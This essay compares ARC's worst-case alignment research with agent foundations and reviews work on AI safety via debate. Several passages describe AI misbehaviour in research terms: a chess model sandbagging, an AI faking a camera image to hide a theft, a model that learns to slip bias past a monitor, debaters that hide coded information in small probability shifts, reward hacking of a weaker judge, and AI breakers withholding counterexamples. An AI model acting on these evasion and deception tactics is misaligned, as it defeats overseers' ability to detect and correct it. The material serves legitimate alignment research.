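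The two approaches are more similar than the argument between Wentworth and Christiano makes them seem. ARC's two-sensor proposal also picks out the diamond as the common cause of two readings, and Christiano hopes to handle the tangled cases by referring to things through the regularities they cause. The agent-foundations side has done better here, because it has a theorem and ARC has only a sketch. But the theorem is about concepts and doesn't cover goals or choices. Wentworth has described his work as looking like "a much more ambitious version of interpretability". The theorem supports the claim that ELK needs a theory of concepts, which is weaker than the claim that alignment needs a theory of agents.

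Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, has defended the stronger claim. His test case is an AI that reasons step by step in English while people reward reasoning they like. Its task is to produce a solution to ELK that Christiano would find no fault with. Samin expects the rewards to teach the AI to write agreeable sentences and hide its real thinking in its choice of words. More generally, he pictures a space of all AI systems powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, where only small regions are safe and most kinds of training tend to lead to the much larger deadly regions. He therefore rejects every proposal that lacks an explicit reason to expect training to end in a safe region, and he says that every specific proposal he has heard lacks one.

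Samin calls the essay "mostly a dump of intuitions" and says that it does not fully justify its conclusion. His standard resembles ARC's, since worst-case research also rejects a training method that relies on luck in how a model generalizes. This standard rules out tinkering in the hope that it works, and it would rule out ARC's plans if they stayed as incomplete as they are now. To get from this standard to agent foundations, Samin also needs the premise that any good reason to trust a training method must be stated in terms of agents and their goals. ARC is betting that a reason can instead be stated in terms of how a network's weights produce its behavior.

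## Whether explanations can do without the concept of a goal

In 2026, a reader questioned ARC's bet by asking Christiano about a model that plays chess well in most games but in some situations decides not to. Someone who could read the model's goals might notice this, but people will not be able to read ARC's explanations. Christiano replied that "the word 'trying' will never appear in any outputs from this system". Instead, he said, people would ask how likely the model is to win a particular game, and the estimate would be lower in games where the model isn't trying.

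### Asking about results

Suppose a chess model first checks whether its opponent's name is on a list. If the name is on the list, the model moves at random and wins 2% of its games. Otherwise, it searches for the best move and wins 90%. A full explanation of the model's wins has to include both the search that produces them and the check that switches the search on. An estimator with this explanation would work out that the search won't run against a new opponent on the list. It would then put the chance of winning at 2%, without needing a rule for deciding whether the model wants to win.

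Christiano proposes detecting a takeover by estimating how likely people are to find something horribly wrong if they investigate. This also requires developers to describe a result they would recognize, but not a motive. He concedes that the estimate would not change if a model could hide all the evidence. Other questions, such as what people would find after shutting down every AI, are designed to close this gap, but he thinks answering them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment.

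A low number also doesn't reveal whether a model is weak or holding back. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a measure of the difference:

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's actual performance, R₀ is its performance without using its abilities, and R* is its performance if it used them fully. Suppose two chess models each win 45% of their games and would win none without using their abilities. The first scores 0.5 if it could win 90%, while the second scores 1 if 45% is the best it can do. An estimator would return 45% for both, so developers who suspect a model of hiding its abilities in a test would have to ask something else, such as how often it would win if it had more to gain.

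### Food on the shelf

An explanation may involve goals even if the question doesn't mention them. Matolcsi, for example, expects to find food in a shop because the shop employs fairly competent people whose job is to stock the shelves, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He calls this a teleological explanation, one that relies on somebody's purpose, and thinks that concise explanations of events in a world full of agents need such steps.

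The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had used the same term in 2022 for the explanation that a model predicts well because training made it match reality. ARC can leave out that kind of purpose, since the finished weights determine what the model does, whatever process produced them. Leaving out the shop's staff is harder, because they are part of the world the model has to predict.

A list of every supplier and delivery route would be a much longer explanation than "the staff want full shelves", and it would fail if a flood closed a road. The short explanation would still work, because competent staff would find another route. Christiano plans to learn facts about the outside world by prediction, so a learned description of the staff would probably contain something that works like a goal, even if nobody calls it one.

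But the explanation "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is very competent" is just as short, and it predicts the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the image. ARC therefore has to allow some teleological steps but not too many, and Matolcsi never learned what limit it would set. He expected ARC to answer, again, that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the AI has, an answer he had already found too vague.

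The problem gets worse if the AI hires people or builds another AI. An explanation that stops at "they will do what the AI wants" does not reveal whether they will protect the diamond or tamper with the camera. Christiano agrees that this is dangerous, but replies that even an aligned AI carries no guarantee about its successors. That is a sensible limit on what ARC promises, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's question about explanations. It also doesn't cover hired people, who can't be inspected the way an AI's weights can.

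Christiano's own method suggests a better answer, which is to ask about something other than the goal. If the AI wants the camera to show a diamond, an estimator can predict from that goal what the camera will show, but not what an inspector would find on the pedestal. To estimate what the inspector would find, the estimator would have to use more of the AI's plan, including what the AI told the people it hired. This answer helps less with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for the reason the camera shows a diamond. It also fails if the AI's goal includes fooling the inspector.

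### Defining agents, intent and deception

Other researchers have tried to define these terms exactly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. The mouse therefore heads right, but it would head left if the experimenters made the cheese more likely to be there and it learned of the change. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

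A thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would not adapt if somebody turned the heater into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained model, because its weights no longer change. This is awkward for alignment, since developers deploy the trained model.

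*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent with a similar test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that other action were certain to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

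Experimenters can apply a version of this test without knowing an agent's goal, by fixing an outcome and observing whether the agent's behavior changes. Researchers tried this on GPT-4, which they argue is adaptive enough for the test because it responds to changes in its prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the same result would follow if the added sentence only made GPT-4 notice what the text was about, or if GPT-4 understood the text from the start and the sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

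Ward and three of the same colleagues had already used similar ideas to define deception in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions for S to deceive T about a statement:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

Belief is also defined by behavior here. T believes a statement if T acts as though T had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false.

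### One bluff, two methods

Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack, which T wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, and another 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

If a weak S retreats, it reveals its weakness, so T attacks and S gets 1 point. If it defends, T believes it is strong and doesn't attack, and S gets 2 points. S therefore always defends. When S is weak, this is deception, because T acts as though S were strong and S knows it is weak. S also intends T's decision not to attack, since a weak S would instead retreat and get 3 points if T were certain not to attack.

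ARC's method would start from a result, such as how likely an inspector is to find that an S that defended is weak. To compare the methods, suppose the S that bluffs is a program that receives the rules and calculates its best action. Add an honest program that defends only when strong, and a jammed machine that can only defend:

| Type of S | Chance that an S that defends is weak | Same chance if S knows T cannot attack | Does S deceive T by the causal definition? |
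|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0% | 0% | No |
| Calculating program | 10% | 0% | Yes, when weak |
| Jammed machine | 10% | 10% | No |

The first question reveals both cases in which T can't fully rely on the signal, without using any concept of belief or intent, but it doesn't separate the bluff from the fault. The second question separates them because it changes the game in the same way as the test for intent. Someone with an accurate estimator could therefore reach the same verdict as the definition by asking only about results. The definition is useful because it shows that the second question is worth asking.

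The definition, in turn, may need something like ARC's estimator. Experimenters can easily change the rules of a small game, but they can't stage a convincing opportunity to take over a country. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well an agent's behavior alone can predict what it will do in a new environment, even assuming that a world model guides its actions. An estimator that works from the weights would have more information.

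*AI Deception* (2025) takes a position between the two methods. It calls a signal deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favor, whatever the sender intends. Because the jammed machine's signal prevents an attack whenever the machine is weak, the machine would plausibly count as deceptive by this definition, and that may be all T needs to know.

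### What the definitions have not settled

Later work has found problems with the causal definitions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another that is essentially the same causal model. The paper replaces the algorithm's yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

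*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) objects that this still leaves the observer to choose the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that a causal model can identify an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. ARC's questions also depend on people's choices, as the commenter who called alignment a relation pointed out, but people can choose a result to ask about without deciding what a mouse wants.

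The definitions are also hard to apply to real models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the clear examples of strategic deception they would need to test a detector. In one of their cases, training rewarded a model for summarizing loan applications with a bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. This could be a plan to deceive the monitor or just a reflex, and Smith and colleagues expect it is a reflex. Estimating how much an applicant's nationality changes the decision would reveal the bias in either case.

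*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes experiments meant to separate such cases. A model that made an illegal trade can protect the profit by denying it, but a model that made no such trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. A model that favors the falsehood only when it brings a benefit is probably responding to the advantage of misleading someone. In tests on two families of models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behavior without the supposed mechanism behind it, but also direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving. Even this evidence does not show that the model originated the goal, because the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

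*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that behavioral experiments can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalizes perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

ARC therefore has good reason to keep goals out of the specification. Developers can name a result they want to prevent without waiting for researchers to agree on what an agent is. It is less clear that ARC can keep goals out of the explanation. The shortest explanation of the calculating program is that it works out how many points each action would earn and chooses the one that earns the most. Without that step, an explanation would have to list what the program does under every possible set of rules. The search for explanations has to find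 this step, whether or not anyone calls it a goal. In a schemer, a step like this would produce both the good behavior and the betrayal. Gradient descent can build such a step without a theory of goals, and ARC is betting that an automated search can also find it without one.

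## A strategy with no known counterexample against a theory of ideal agents

Worst-case research aims at a training algorithm that nobody can break, and agent foundations aims at definitions and theorems about agents. Anyone deciding which program to support has to weigh two very different kinds of result:

| | Worst-case research | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as finished | A precise, competitive algorithm with no plausible failure story, or a simple case that defeats every algorithm | Exact definitions of goals, agents and trust, with theorems about them |
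| What signals progress | The remaining failure stories need more and stranger assumptions | One definition answers many questions that looked separate |
| What a failure teaches | Which family of strategies to rule out | Which intuition about agents contradicts itself |
| What it assumes about future AI | Developers still train it by something like gradient descent | It contains agents with goals, however people built them |
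| How it would reach a laboratory | Developers change their training procedure | Engineers use the theory to design systems, inspect them and predict where approximations fail |

In *My research methodology*, Christiano hopes "at best" for convincing arguments that the algorithm is safe and some years of failing to find a plausible failure story. He never expected a proof of safety. Researchers would also need experiments to measure quantities that the theory leaves open. For example, theorists might show that aligning a system raises its cost by a bounded factor, but developers would need to know whether that factor is 1.01 or 101.

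### What survival is worth

How much we can trust an unbroken algorithm depends on how thoroughly people have tried to break it. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, held up through decades of attacks. SIKE, a method designed to resist quantum computers, grew out of a 2011 proposal and reached the fourth round of the US government's competition for new standards, but two researchers broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary processor and used a theorem from 1997 that nobody had previously connected with the cipher.

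An alignment strategy would face a less reliable test than a cipher does. When a cipher is broken, anyone can confirm it by reading a secret message, but careful researchers can disagree about whether a failure story is plausible. Fewer people would also be looking for flaws. In its ELK contest, ARC asked outsiders to propose strategies, and its own researchers looked for counterexamples.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests measuring a plan's "safety margin", which is the number of its assumptions that can fail without leaving it unsupported. Suppose one argument for a plan's safety relies on assumptions A and B, another on A and C, and a third on B and C. If any one assumption is false, one argument still stands, so the margin is 1. A plan with a single argument has a margin of zero, and Demski would be delighted to have even a plan like that. He warns that people can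 easily inflate the margin by accepting weak arguments.

A correctly proved theorem is true regardless of how many people have tried to refute it, but it may not apply to the systems people train. The strong guarantees of logical induction apply to a reasoner that nobody would train, and no theorem connects that reasoner to a neural network.

### Debate and its first theorem

AI safety via debate, which came from outside ARC, has gone through both kinds of test. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question too hard for a person to judge, narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle it.

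*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library, and they end up disagreeing over which version of the library is installed. A person can check this in a moment without understanding the rest of the program.

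The 2018 paper proved that debate can, in principle, settle any question in PSPACE with a judge who has only polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. A false conclusion must rest on at least one false claim. A perfect opponent always attacks that claim, so the judge only has to check the last step. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

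### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano closed several loopholes. For instance, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, so they added a rule for AI debaters that lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement.

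Researchers studying debate could not close a loophole they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater argues that it has no such factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which one could find the factors by repeating the process with different values of X, but nobody knows how to do that. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a valid proof.

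Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to dismiss this argument, but the ones about physics were harder to recognize. In their general recipe for defending a wrong answer, a debater picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has roughly an even chance of being true, then argues that it implies the answer. After many such steps, the debater has accumulated false claims to build on but doesn't know which claims are false.

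If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because nearly every step in the flawed one is also correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly claims with a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly. A debater could write out the proof of such a claim, so no debate would be needed.

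Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The experiments added evidence that people can produce such arguments in ordinary language about ordinary questions. That made the failure story much more plausible, which inventing stories on paper could not have done.

### The repair and its price

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument, which gives up most of the efficiency that made debate attractive. Their prover-estimator protocol of 2025 brings back the narrowing of the question but changes who does what:

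1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges it.

Alice earns points if she correctly predicts whether Bob's later probabilities, or the person's final judgment, will be higher or lower than Bob's earlier probabilities. Bob loses whatever she gains. Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice says 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

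The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by slightly lowering his probabilities for many subclaims at once. Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing the majority means overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favorable study has a ¼ chance of being overturned and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 99 essential steps has a ρ of 99, because one error at a random step invalidates it. The protocol is therefore poorly suited to long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims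 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

The paper proves that an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average reward against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer its subclaims. It also proves that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low without using much more compute than she does, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

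"Not too far above" holds only when there are few subclaims per round. With q subclaims, the bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by gradient descent, but each step requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could train him this way. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds the good opponent that the theorem shows exists.

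The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the others) instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and fixed the error. So a theorem can need a breaker too, although in mathematics everyone can agree on when the breaker has succeeded.

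Barnes admired the original proof but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her examples were long arguments in which a few errors could overturn the conclusion, and stability excludes such arguments.

### A limit on every repair of this kind

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the protocol with a simpler one. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to debate further.

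Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but most do not. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random will reveal an error more than a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error could reverse the majority. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and he wins without checking any papers.

With three levels of such claims, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, and a 99% chance of catching it over about 300 debates. Human judges would have to answer 970,299 questions to check everything. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice.

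Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but cannot use any knowledge of how they reach their answers. For an argument with d levels and sensitivity ρ at each, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers to check the argument reliably. The stability requirement therefore applies to every black-box protocol, and a better protocol would have to drop the black-box assumption, which all earlier theory of debate shares. Christiano hoped that worst-case research would produce this kind of result if it could not find a working algorithm. The proof was possible for debate because its inventors began with an exact mathematical model, which ELK still lacks.

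### Problems that the theorems leave out

The theorems also assume that people judge the final subclaims correctly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure does not apply to tricks in general, but a debater trained against a judge would also keep the tricks that work.

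A debate can reach a correct verdict and still be unsafe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the 2024 protocol, in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. A debater can change each probability slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter. Small enough changes don't affect its chance of winning, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The reporters in ARC's ELK contest could similarly hide a code in their answers. The paper proposes a check for persistent small errors, which makes this strategy harder but does not rule out others.

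### What happened in training

Debate theory leaves out the inner workings of AI systems but describes ideal players who choose good strategies. Like agent foundations, it therefore needs a reason to expect trained networks to behave like its ideal players.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long texts. The two models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between what the theory rewards and what gradient descent can learn, not merely to a lack of scale. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because both players were copies of a model with only a billion weights.

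A simpler form of debate has worked at a larger scale. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticize solutions and the judge saw the criticism, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

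This worked only after the researchers limited the criticism to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. No theorem had predicted this. The experiment also had only one round of criticism, so it did not test the recursive arguments that the theorems cover. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the experimental results on debate as mixed and calls the exploitation of judges an open problem.

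### The two records

ARC has published a large collection of strategies with known counterexamples, a precise conjecture about coincidences, and a theorem about wide random networks. It has set aside anomaly detection and its direct search for an honest reporter, and it has not yet given developers a training method.

Agent foundations has produced logical induction, the theorems on natural latents, and an account of the problems of embedded agency. Its main contribution to practice is a set of concepts, such as "deceptive alignment", a term from a 2019 paper on learned optimization that Garrabrant co-wrote. Experimenters have similarly taken problems from ARC, as in their work with "quirky" models and tests for faked measurements. Both schools have helped practitioners ask better questions but have not yet given them methods they can use.

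The two programs differ more in how easily an outsider could notice that they are failing. For example, the first phase of ARC's estimation contest contradicted what ARC had said it expected. Demski and Garrabrant don't claim that any particular insight is necessary, so no single result could count against their program in this way. But anomaly detection is not yet even a conjecture, whereas logical induction is a finished result that later theorists can rely on.

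### The odds

In August 2026, Christiano estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down too early and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. If these events were independent, the chance that existing methods break down and ARC has a replacement ready would be 2 to 3%. He expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional opportunity because the stakes are so high and few other projects offer as much. He argues for ARC's work as a backup plan, and would still have most alignment researchers do scientific work on existing systems.

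The nearest equivalent to Christiano's estimate from agent foundations is Soares's estimate in 2022 that the work would take a century at its existing pace. The estimates measure different things because Soares was describing a whole field and Christiano was describing one organization with a deadline. Both men think success in time is unlikely, but only Christiano said how soon failure might show (within 6 to 12 months).

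### Handing the mathematics to AI

These estimates depend on who does the research. Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate technical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and he set out to hire someone to lead that effort. A problem is easy to hand over if it is stated exactly and its answer can be checked. In his June essay for ARC, Winer says that its work on estimators is easy to divide among many people. One academic could extend the method to transformers (the networks behind language models), another to abstract computers called Turing machines, and a third to a system from condensed matter physics. An AI system could take on the same tasks, since anyone can compare a new estimator's error with that of sampling.

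Other parts of ARC's agenda are harder to hand over. Winer describes many of ARC's ideas about finding structure in trained networks as half-baked, and says the questions about real data take too much background to explain to outsiders. An AI that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would still need someone to define "mechanistic" for it, or to recognize a good definition when it proposes one. Christiano thinks AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" for some time, because training rewards what looks good in the short term.

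The error in the theorem about debate illustrates the difference. A capable human or AI prover could have discovered that the theorem was false as stated, but replacing the faulty definition also took judgment about which arguments people ought to trust. Agent foundations consists largely of such judgments, so automation helps it less at first. Still, once Garrabrant and his colleagues had defined what it means to exploit a market, proving the consequences was work of a kind AI can now do. If proofs become easy to produce, good definitions will be the scarcer part of both programs, which strengthens the case for having people work on unclear concepts now.

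Automation could also make a strategy's survival stronger evidence for it, because thousands of AI breakers could attack what a handful of people once examined, but only if the breakers report what they find. A model trying to get a flawed strategy adopted could withhold a counterexample. AI builders pose the same danger, as in Samin's example of an AI that writes a solution to ELK that Christiano can't fault. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, but no such checker exists for the claim that a failure story is implausible.

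### Combining the two, or doing without them

Demski combines the two programs by using the builder-breaker game to find terms that need defining. He advises researchers to play it on the whole alignment problem first, because someone who starts with a subproblem may solve it in a form that fits no overall plan. He also offers a sign of progress that works for both schools. If the breaker's best objection is a small technical one, the plan is probably good enough to deserve a more exact statement, since a breaker who thought it hopeless would have attacked the main idea. Objections to debate have followed this pattern, moving from whether honest debaters can win at all to which kind of probability belongs in a definition.

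Many empirical researchers would say that alignment needs neither program. Researchers limited the critic's words after watching a training run go wrong, and Christiano's figures imply a 70 to 80% chance that existing methods do not break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano accepts much of this view, and now thinks that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding of AI systems and paid too much attention to inventing new methods.

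Christiano still wants a theoretical backup because he expects the empirical methods to fail together if they fail at all. Methods for shaping how models generalize all depend on models not learning to play along with training. Monitoring depends on people being able to recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out. Better tests would reveal that a model is misaligned, but the developers might then have no way to fix it. Delay would help, but Christiano expects it to add months or years, not decades, and he expects immediate threats to take up most people's attention during that time. An empirical researcher can reply that AI systems will do much of the theory in that time. But this requires people to tell good conceptual work from work that only looks good, which is the problem that debate and ELK were meant to solve.
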